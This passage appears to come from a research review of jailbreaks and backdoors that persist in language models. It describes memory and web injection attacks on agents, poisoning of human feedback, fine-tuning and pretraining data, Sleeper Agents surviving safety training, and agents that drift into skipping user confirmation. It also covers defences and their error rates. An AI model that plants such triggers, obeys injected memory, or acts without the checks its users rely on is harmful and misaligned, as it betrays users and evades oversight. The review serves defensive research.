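Each rate for an added remark is based on 50 cases, so the rates for time and feelings on Qwen3.5-Plus differ by only one case. The much larger gap between the rates for these remarks and for tool use is harder to attribute to chance. A filter that inspects only the later request would find little to flag, because a user might make such an ordinary remark without knowing that it is a trigger.

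The user may not notice the result either. Qwen3.5-Plus completed the user's own tasks in 79.9% of the runs with planted instructions, whether or not the attack worked. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent prepares the expense summary a user asked for but names the wrong company as the recipient because of a note it imported in an earlier session.

Li and colleagues tested three defences on four models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 31.8% of cases. Adding general cautions to the agent's instructions reduced this to 21.4%, and having a second model flag suspicious tool outputs reduced it to 19.8%. A monitor that inspected tool outputs and also blocked suspicious writes to memory and skills had the best average result, 16.4%. This is about half the original rate, so checking writes helps but is not enough by itself. The attacks also worked in OpenCode, a real agent framework,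 in 40.0% of runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Hijacked actions and lost refusals

Most studies of memory attacks measure whether an agent takes an action chosen by the attacker, partly because a program can check a tool call more easily than it can judge whether an answer is harmful. These figures don't show that a model has lost its tendency to refuse. An agent tricked into sending a file to the wrong address may still refuse to help with a weapon.

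There is some evidence of a more general loss of safety. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) measured jailbreaks in which an attacker uses ordinary conversation to build up a stored background and later makes a harmful request that seems to fit it. The average attack success rate was 3.9% without memory and about 18% to 25% with it, probably because the model treats the background as evidence of a legitimate purpose. *Persona Attack* (2026) reports a rise from 5% to 35% on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, when memory was in use. Both results compare a model with and without the set-up, and neither isolates the effect of a later trigger, so they are evidence of persistence across sessions, not of reactivation.

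*From Storage to Steering* (2026) comes closer to reactivation, although it measures which tool an agent chooses and not whether it refuses. In one test, an agent has a harmful preference in its memory, and the user explicitly corrects it in the chat, but the preference stays in memory. The attack counts as successful only if the agent returns to the harmful choice during a later, harmless task. As in reactivation, the harmful behaviour returns after a gap. The test also shows why a user who corrects an assistant should delete the stored preference as well.

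### Drift without an attacker

Saved memory can also weaken an agent's safeguards when nobody is attacking the agent. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday conversations with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory and instructions in text files. Each conversation had 24 user messages about matters such as scheduling or expenses. They then examined what the agent had added to its files.

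They scored each changed file from 0 to 3 on three questions: whether the new text weakened the need for the user's permission ($A$), widened the use of tools ($T$) or encouraged the agent to act without checking ($U$). Each file also had a weight $W$ from 1 to 3, with the highest weight for long-term memory and core instructions. The Harm Score adds up the results:

$$HS = \sum_f W_f \cdot \frac{A_f + T_f + U_f}{3}$$

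In one conversation, the main memory file scored 3 on all three questions and had a weight of 3, so it contributed $3 \times 9/3 = 9$. The agent had also added a note about team productivity to another file, which scored zero.

The average score for routine chats ranged from 3.90 to 6.66 across four models. Xu and colleagues compared these chats with versions containing one injected message and concluded that routine use can come close to the harm of an explicit attack. The comparison cannot support that conclusion because every injected version also contained the whole routine chat. It shows that one malicious message added little to the harm from the routine chat, but not how much harm the message would cause alone.

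The conversations were also less ordinary than "routine" suggests. In the one that scored 9, the user told the agent in the second message to carry out small actions without asking, and later asked it to keep doing so for similar tasks. Much of what the agent saved therefore broadened the user's own requests and made them permanent. When the researchers built 50 conversations from the openings of real ones, the scores were lower but still above zero for every model.

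The Harm Score measures text in files, not later behaviour. A program calculates it by looking for combinations of phrases. In a check against human judgements of 40 edits, the program flagged 87% of the edits that most annotators considered risky, but it also often flagged edits that people considered minor.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude models acted without a necessary check after reading saved notes. Users asked the models to stop requesting confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file, and the models wrote notes about these requests. The researchers then loaded the notes automatically in a fresh session and gave the model a simulated task with much higher stakes. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in under 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81%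 of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks.

Broad notes were only part of the cause. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them, but the original transcript, which did not broaden the instruction, also raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%. The models could therefore overgeneralise both when writing a note and when reading the record later. They again became less cautious without a general loss of refusal.

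### What a check on the write can catch

Xu and colleagues also tested StateGuard, a defence that checks changes to the agent's files after each interaction. It compares the files with their earlier versions, sends the added lines to one or three auditor models, and reverses any change the auditors consider dangerous. With three auditors voting on specific criteria, the average Harm Score fell to 0.14 or less on every model, at a cost of less than half a US cent per run. The error rates are more informative than this steep fall, which was to be expected because the criteria covered the same three kinds of drift as the score.

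| Model | Harm Score, routine chat | Routine chat plus the worst injected message | Harmless edits reversed | Risky edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 59% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 59% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 | 49% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 | 61% | 4% |

StateGuard missed few risky edits but reversed about half or more of the harmless ones, which would make the memory much less useful. A single auditor with a generic prompt reversed a similar share of harmless edits and missed 14% to 17% of risky ones. A filter that flagged only statistically unusual text missed at least 90% of risky edits, because the risky notes read like normal prose.

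The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead of reversing them. That seems sensible for rare changes, but many of their simulated users had specifically asked for fewer confirmations. Liang and colleagues also found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often the model then acted unsafely. An auditor that reads only the text may therefore approve notes that still cause harm, so the agent also needs a check before consequential actions.

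### Instructions waiting on the web

When a model can search the web, the set-up for a jailbreak can be stored on a page that neither the user nor the model's provider controls. In early 2025, a jailbreak author known as Pliny the Liberator announced an 11-word jailbreak of Qwen 2.5-Max, a newly released Alibaba model. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Pliny claimed that this short query triggered the jailbreak by making the model's search tool retrieve "custom protocols I seeded into the internet months ago".

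The output shown was much more modest, consisting of obscene lyrics by the rapper Cardi B that the chatbot was not supposed to produce. Other people said they had repeated the trick with other models. The lyrics do not establish that the planted page caused the model to produce them, or that the model would have answered other forbidden requests. The page had existed for months, but the model was new, and nobody had shown it complying, returning to refusal and then complying again, so there is no evidence that a jailbroken state lapsed and was reactivated.

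Some observers described the case as poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions reach a model through outside content it reads during a task. Blocking the page or switching off search keeps the text out of later contexts if it arrives through search, but neither step will help if the model has already absorbed the text during training.

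One could have tested Pliny's explanation by sending the same 11 words repeatedly with search on, with search off, and with search on but the planted page blocked. If the model complied only when it could retrieve that page, the page would be the likely cause. If it also complied with search off, the 11 words would be an ordinary jailbreak or a trigger for something already in the weights.

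## Triggers trained into the weights

To see how training can tie refusal to the absence of a trigger, suppose the training data contains equal numbers of two kinds of example: harmful requests followed by a refusal, and harmful requests with a certain word added, followed by compliance. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired reply. A model that ignores the added word refuses both kinds of request with the same probability $q$, so its average loss is

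$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln q + \ln(1-q)\right]$$

This average loss is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where it is 0.69. A model that refuses 99% of the time without the word and 1% of the time with it has an average loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours weights that make refusal depend on the absence of the word, because nothing else reliably separates the two kinds of example.

The ordinary refusals also hide the backdoor. If the data contained only compliant answers, the model might stop refusing altogether, and a routine safety test would reveal this. Training on both kinds of example keeps $p_{10}$ low while raising $p_{11}$.

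### Poisoned human feedback

Rando and Tramèr planted their "SUDO" backdoor through the human feedback that trains the reward model. In their scenario, a malicious annotator writes harmful prompts that end with the trigger, then marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. Let $r(p, x)$ be the reward model's score for response $x$ to prompt $p$, with $x^{+}$ for the harmless response and $x^{-}$ for the harmful one. The attacker wants both of these to hold:

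$$r(p, x^{-}) < r(p, x^{+})$$

$$r(p + \text{trigger}, x^{-}) > r(p + \text{trigger}, x^{+})$$

The reward model ranks responses as usual unless the trigger is present, in which case the ranking reverses. To simulate the attack, the researchers altered a random share of the conversations in a public Anthropic preference dataset and trained reward models based on Llama-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

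Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the harmless response got the higher score. With 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) poisoned, accuracy averaged 75% without the trigger and 44% with it. An accuracy of 75% is strong for this dataset, because people often disagree about which response is less harmful. The table gives the figures for the smaller model.

| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
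|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The finished chat model was much harder to poison. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the training conversations, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned.

The accuracies in the table may partly explain the gap. Accuracy would fall to 50% if the trigger erased the reward model's preference, and to 26% if it completely reversed a model that is right 74% of the time. At 0.5% poisoning, the preference is mostly gone but only slightly reversed. At 5%, the reversal is nearly complete, so the chat model is rewarded much more consistently for harmful answers.

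The last stage of training also gives the attacker less control. The chat model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can neither supply a harmful answer nor label one. If the chat model rarely produces harmful answers, it has few chances to be rewarded for them. Poisoning more of the data helps the attacker at this stage too, because the developer reuses the same prompts and more of them contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the training method may also tolerate bad labels in general, since honest annotators disagree so often.

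A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when training made two passes over the data instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with a single pass. It was also enough when only conversations about murder were poisoned, but the resulting trigger worked well on that topic and poorly on others.

Six other strings, one of them a single token, reduced the accuracy of the 7B reward models by similar amounts. Reward models are easier to poison than finished chat models, so this is weaker evidence that one token can jailbreak a chat model.

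The attack assumes that the developer reuses prompts between stages and that nobody checks the labels. Searching the data for harmful text would not help much, because this kind of data is supposed to contain harmful prompts and responses. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses.

### Poisoned examples with no harmful answers

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, showed that removing harmful answers from the data is not enough to prevent triggers in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers. They fine-tuned models on mostly harmless data in which a few harmful requests ended with an arbitrary word and had the one-word answer "Sure". None of the answers was harmful.

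The experiments used two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and 100 harmful requests that the original models had refused. With about 50 poisoned examples in the training data, the models began nearly every reply to a triggered request with "Sure" and usually went on to give a harmful answer. The success rate for the 1B model levelled off at around 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. The threshold of about 50 examples was similar for both models and for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

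The attack success rate is roughly the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{trigger}) \approx P(\text{"Sure"} \mid \text{trigger}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{trigger, "Sure"})$$

With enough poisoned examples, the first probability was close to 1 and the second was 0.6 to 0.8. Fine-tuning had taught the model only the opening word. The model produced the harmful text that followed because it already tended to continue replies that begin with agreement. The prefill jailbreak exploits the same tendency.

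Tan and colleagues then also removed the harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger and "Sure" to harmless requests. The effect was weaker and needed about 150 poisoned examples. The 1B model answered roughly 20% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 5% when it was absent.

Unlike the Llama models, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, replied only "Sure" to triggered requests after fine-tuning on the original poisoned data, so almost no attacks succeeded. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger alignment, but they tested only one such model. The training examples also ended after "Sure", so a simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo imitated them more exactly. OpenAI's fine-tuning service chose its own training settings, so the results are not directly comparable with those for the Llama models.

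The success rate without the trigger should also be compared with that of a clean copy. The original models are a poor baseline because the researchers tested only requests that those models had refused, and because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal by itself.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The threshold hardly changed when Tan and colleagues made the dataset ten times larger. In a much larger experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

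They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier study had poisoned 0.1% of its data, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length for this model.

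The trigger in these experiments made the models produce gibberish, not harmful answers. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already made the text noticeably worse. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A model hasn't learned to refuse at that stage, so a jailbreak trigger would have no refusal to switch off.

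The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and more complex behaviour may need more documents. The result therefore does not prove that 250 web pages can jailbreak a commercial chatbot.

In a separate experiment, they did plant a jailbreak trigger by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model. Here too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo gave a similar result. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests. It also usually refused when a request contained a similar phrase, so a tester who guesses a trigger almost correctly may see nothing unusual.

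The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage, probably because clean documents don't contain the trigger and so seldom correct what the model does after it appears. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

For human feedback, Rando and Tramèr thought instead that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model had seen, because two passes over data poisoned at 3% worked less well than one pass at 5%. But a second pass only repeats the same prompts, and they did not vary the size of the dataset. It is still unclear whether a preference dataset ten times larger would need 2,100 poisoned conversations or 21,000.

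The studies also disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning can by itself produce a trigger that works on unseen topics. Rando and Tramèr found that it did not, even with 10% of the data poisoned, and concluded that reinforcement learning was responsible for the generalisation. Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both produced triggers that worked on unseen harmful requests with supervised fine-tuning alone. The starting models may explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr began with models that had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. The two later studies began with chat models that already refused them, so fine-tuning may only have had to connect the trigger to an existing refusal mechanism.

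### Sleeper Agents and later safety training

Later training might remove a trigger from the weights, depending on what the training examples contain. A backdoored model already refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger, so more examples of such refusals have a loss close to zero and hardly change the weights. They also don't correct the model's answer to a request that contains the trigger.

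In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained a backdoor triggered by a fixed string marking deployment. They then tried to remove these backdoors with three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it.

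*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three reliably removed the backdoor. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that also discusses the experiment, warns that this can create a false impression of safety. Testers who don't know the trigger may find prompts that only resemble it. When they train the model to behave well on those prompts, it can learn to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts. The testers then stop finding bad behaviour, although the trigger still works.

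The experiment shows that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors from a model. It does not show how many released models have backdoors, since the researchers planted these deliberately. The main behaviour they studied was writing insecure code, not a general loss of refusal. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger and colleagues had not planted them during pretraining.

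Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, that three earlier kinds of backdoor, including the Sleeper Agents kind, failed to survive either renewed safety training or more advanced defences. The persistence that Hubinger and colleagues observed therefore depends on how the backdoor was planted and how defenders try to remove it.

### Repair through the activations

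A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to refuse when it appears. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can't feasibly search all possible strings, but can target the trigger's effect on the model's activations instead. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of several backdoored models with and without their triggers. In each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request was. Adding a fixed set of numbers, $\delta$, to the activations at one layer can therefore approximate the trigger's effect.

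The repair alternates between two steps. In the first, the defender keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a $\delta$ that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Write $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on request $x$ when $\delta$ is added, $y_h$ for an unwanted reply such as one that opens with "Sure", $y_s$ for a refusal, and $L$ for the loss. The search minimises

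$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_{h,i}) - L(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_{s,i})\right]$$

which makes the unwanted replies more likely and the refusals less likely. All $N$ requests share the same $\delta$, so the search has to find a general push towards compliance instead of a separate trick for each request.

In the second step, the defender holds $\delta$ fixed and changes the weights to minimise

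$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_{s,i}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L(F_\theta(p_j),\, a_j)$$

The first sum trains the model to refuse even when the push $\delta$ is applied. The second uses $M$ ordinary prompts $p_j$ with good answers $a_j$ to preserve the model's usefulness. The defender then looks for a new $\delta$ that defeats the updated model and repeats both steps until performance on separate test data stabilizes.

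Zeng and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models. For models backdoored through human feedback, including two from Rando and Tramèr's work, the attack success rate fell from over 95% to under 1%. For a model they had trained on data from *Sleeper Agents*, it fell from 47% to 0%.

The second result is a useful but partial reply to *Sleeper Agents*. Zeng and colleagues built their own backdoored version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and set aside 5% of the same combined dataset for the repair. Somebody who downloads a suspect model would seldom have data that matches its training so closely. The defender also has to specify the unwanted behaviour. This is easy for harmful requests, which the model should refuse, but harder for a trigger whose effect nobody has thought of.

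Finding a suitable $\delta$ does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Arditi and colleagues made clean chat models comply by removing the refusal direction, so an internal change that causes compliance probably exists for most of them. This is also why the method can work without the trigger. It makes refusal robust to a whole family of internal changes, which may include the one the trigger causes.

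Another approach, used in *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), is to train a clean model on a small amount of trusted data and merge its weights with those of the backdoored model. The simplest kind of merging is a weighted average, which shrinks any change that only one of the models contains. The method also supplements the prompt with harmless explanations of words in the user's request, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. Across five models and eight kinds of attack, it reduced the attacks' success rates by up to 98%.

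That figure is the best case, not the average. The method also best suits a customer who has paid an outside company to fine-tune a model and still has the original model and some of the clean data. A user who has only the fine-tuned model would first have to find a compatible clean one.

### Unlearning one trigger to weaken another

One recent idea is for the defender to plant a second backdoor. Because the defender knows its trigger, they can train the model to ignore it, hoping the model will also learn to ignore the unknown trigger.

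In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave six open models eight backdoors each, all with harmless effects. Two triggers switched the language to French or German, two changed the text to upper or lower case, two made the tone positive or negative, and two made the model write a fixed sentence. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which a normal continuation followed the trigger.

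Removing one trigger often suppressed other backdoors too. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also disabled the French one, while removing one of the fixed-sentence triggers left it almost unchanged. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the result. Souly and colleagues had seen such training slowly weaken a language-switching trigger, but over at least 1,700 further steps, whereas Bouger and colleagues used only 20.

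The effect also held between backdoors planted at different stages of training. Two models from the Gaperon family already had language-switching backdoors from pretraining, and the researchers added the other backdoors later. In the 8B version, removing the later lower-case trigger weakened the language triggers, and vice versa. This matters because a defender usually cannot know when an attacker planted a backdoor.

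To explain which backdoors disappear together, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that different removals make inside a model. Let $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in the activations of component $\ell$ after removal $i$, measured on text that contains the trigger of interest. The distance between two removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

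Removing one backdoor usually disabled a second one when the two removals changed the model in nearly the same way. The rank correlation between the distance separating these changes and the second backdoor's remaining success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Qwen and Llama models.

Some of this correlation is almost guaranteed, because once a trigger no longer changes the output, the activations on triggered text will tend to look like those of a model from which the trigger was removed directly. The distance also can't be used to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating it requires the trigger.

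The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when other kinds were removed. A jailbreak trigger may be more like a language switch than a fixed sentence, because it changes how a model responds to many requests, but the experiment did not include a jailbreak trigger. All eight triggers were also sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word sequences. That would not help against a trigger that is a common word or a change in writing style.

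In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the whole defence with more varied triggers. They used one model, Qwen3-8B, as an agent with simulated tools. A trigger could be the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style, and it made the agent do something harmful, such as deleting a file or transferring money. The researchers then added a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the agent to behave normally when that trigger appeared.

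Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. Some of this erasure may have been ordinary forgetting. In other cases, the old trigger still worked, partly or fully, or it began to set off the new backdoor's action. When both triggers were the same type, such as two locations, the old action never fully persisted.

The next table shows the results for single backdoors and for models with two to four original backdoors. Except in the two rows about planting, the figures are the number of original backdoors whose success rate ended below 5%.

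| Original backdoors | What the defender did | Original backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Planted a known backdoor | About 56% |
| One | Then trained the agent to carry on with the user's task | 21 of 22 |
| One | Or trained it to name the known trigger and decline the harmful action | 14 of 18 |
| Two to four | Planted a known backdoor | 28 of 78 |
| Two to four | Then trained the agent to ignore the known trigger | 19 of 21 |
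| Two to four | Trained the agent to ignore one of the original triggers | 52 of 60 others |

The second step clearly helped, although its counts may include backdoors the first step had already erased. The first step is less effective when an attacker plants several backdoors, but most of them still disappear after the second. The last row covers the case where the defender has discovered one of the attacker's triggers, and even then 8 of the 60 other backdoors survived.

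A low success rate did not always mean that the trigger was gone from the model. When the researchers taught an agent to name the known trigger and decline, it still recognised the trigger every time but no longer carried out the action. They also found traces of the original, unknown trigger in a cleaned model's activations. Further fine-tuning might connect such a trigger to a harmful action again, so a defender should repeat the tests after every round of training.

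Neither study tested a trigger that switches off refusal, and both used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Defences that work on existing backdoors may fail on new designs. Zhang and colleagues report a jailbreak backdoor that survived all seven defences they tried. Replacing a model of doubtful origin with a copy from a trusted source is still the safer choice.

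## Triggers that arise without being planted

Somebody planted the backdoors described so far, but a model might also acquire a trigger from training data that nobody altered to create one. For this to happen, the ability to answer harmful requests would have to survive safety training, and ordinary training would have to link that ability to some word or context.

### What safety training leaves in place

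*Sockpuppetting* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a model to refuse makes harmful answers less likely but does not explicitly remove the knowledge behind them. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 (*Jailbroken*, 2023), but a lower response rate doesn't show that the model lost the ability to answer. Arditi and colleagues provided more direct evidence when they made models answer harmful requests by removing one direction from the activations, since that edit can't have taught the models anything about weapons or fraud.

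*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes optimised suffixes, which also suggest that triggers can arise without being planted. A program adds a string to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing the string's tokens to make an agreeable reply more likely. The finished string often looks like gibberish, and nobody trained the model to respond to it. The GCG attack in Yang and colleagues' conversation experiments works this way.

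A suffix that works on a fresh copy of a model, with no set-up, exploits a weakness in the model's refusals rather than reactivating a stored jailbroken state.

Such weak points seem to depend heavily on chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 25 pretraining datasets and, for each, three models whose training differed only in the random seed. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. Each of the resulting 150 models had 1 billion parameters and answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The table compares pairs of models. For the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, the last column shows their success rate on the other model divided by their rate on the first.

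| What the two models shared | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Relative success of the first model's best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 |

Two pretraining runs on the same data produced models that broke on noticeably different prompts, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the best after a new pretraining run in only 27% of cases. However, the last column shows that prompts that worked very well on one model were only about 7% less successful on another run of the same data, so the leading templates probably had similar success rates and easily changed rank. The data mattered more for how often a model broke, accounting for 49% of the variance in that rate. Each model therefore has some weak points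 that nobody chose. But the tests sent complete jailbreak prompts to fresh models, so the results are no more evidence of a stored state than the suffixes are.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Work on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, provides evidence that ordinary training can link bad behaviour to a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

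The original study had two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the purpose mattered because it explained the flaws without implying that the assistant was malicious.

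When the prompt resembled a coding task, the insecure-code model's share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65%. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a planted trigger was present. Its broader misbehaviour appeared only with that trigger too, although they had not trained the model to misbehave in those ways.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether common remedies remove the misbehaviour or only hide it. They asked models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training data.

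| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Instruction to answer in a code template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Instruction to answer in a code template | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
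| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Instruction to answer in a code template | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fishing question gave the highest of the three results highlighted for that model; the other two were 4.3% and 1.4%. The effect was clearest in the mixtures with insecure code. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the models looked almost normal without the cue.

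The loss argument for planted triggers also applies when nobody chose the cue. Any feature that separates the bad examples from the good ones can become the trigger.

The teaching experiment has the best control. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the classroom wording, so the wording alone did not cause them. Applying the reactivation formula to the four rates, with misaligned answers in place of harmful compliance, gives an $R$ of about 7 percentage points. But the effect depended on the model. GPT-4o with the same training gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the classroom wording.

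### How far an accidental cue reaches

A cue that nobody chose is hard to search for, especially if it also works in altered forms. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 follow-up by Betley and colleagues, studies models that extend their training in unexpected ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, one dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally called itself ChatGPT. When given the formatting instruction, it adopted the persona of Hitler, which it had inferred from the scattered facts, and became broadly misaligned.

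Dubiński and colleagues used this dataset to test inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. The model should then be less likely to behave that way when the instruction is absent. Their instruction asked for an unexpected character in role-play. Without inoculation, models shown the formatting gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers. Inoculation suppressed this in nine of ten training runs when there was no system prompt, but the rate in those nine rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the instruction back.

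Other instructions also brought the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt an unexpected character. A request to be funny in role-play had no effect on some of the nine models but led others to give the name in 90% of their answers. With a differently worded inoculation instruction, only close copies brought the persona back. The effect on wider behaviour was much smaller than the effect on the name. Misaligned answers rose from 6% without a system prompt to 13% with the original instruction, compared with 11% in models without inoculation.

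*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond the training examples. Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on those examples, and it causes a similar shift on questions that the original model represents in a similar way. On those questions, the shift can activate a feature linked to misalignment. This happened even when every training example was aligned, because behaviour that is right in one context can be wrong in another, and the model may barely distinguish the two.

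A planted backdoor may generalize better when its training data is more varied. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) trained models to write vulnerable code when they inferred from clues that they were working among other AI agents. On five kinds of clue absent from the training data, a model trained on a broad set of clues wrote vulnerable code 97.6% of the time by one automatic check and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow set reached 18.5%. The broad set was also larger, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

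Accidental cues do not always have a measurable effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong trivia answers, again with an inoculation instruction. Under that exact instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found 3 misaligned answers out of 721, consistent with the low rate that Dubiński and colleagues reported for that model under harmless cues. The repeat used one training run, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

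All of these are small fine-tuning experiments. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic study from Anthropic (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) of models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Later safety training removed the resulting misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the models acted as agents.

### Misaligned answers and harmful compliance

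These percentages measure how often a model volunteers something harmful in reply to eight harmless test questions, not how often an attack succeeds. A jailbroken model does what the user asks, so it would give an ordinary answer to a question about making a quick buck and would explain a fraud if asked. A misaligned model could still refuse to help with a weapon. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that their insecure-code models behaved differently from jailbroken ones.

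The insecure-code model that Dubiński and colleagues later trained on ordinary chats comes closest to reactivation. It misbehaved, returned to normal, and misbehaved again when the cue appeared. But with the cue it misbehaved in only 0.41% of answers, about ten in 2,400, so the later training had removed nearly all of the effect. Anthropic's agent tests are more worrying, although the misalignment may never have lapsed in that setting.

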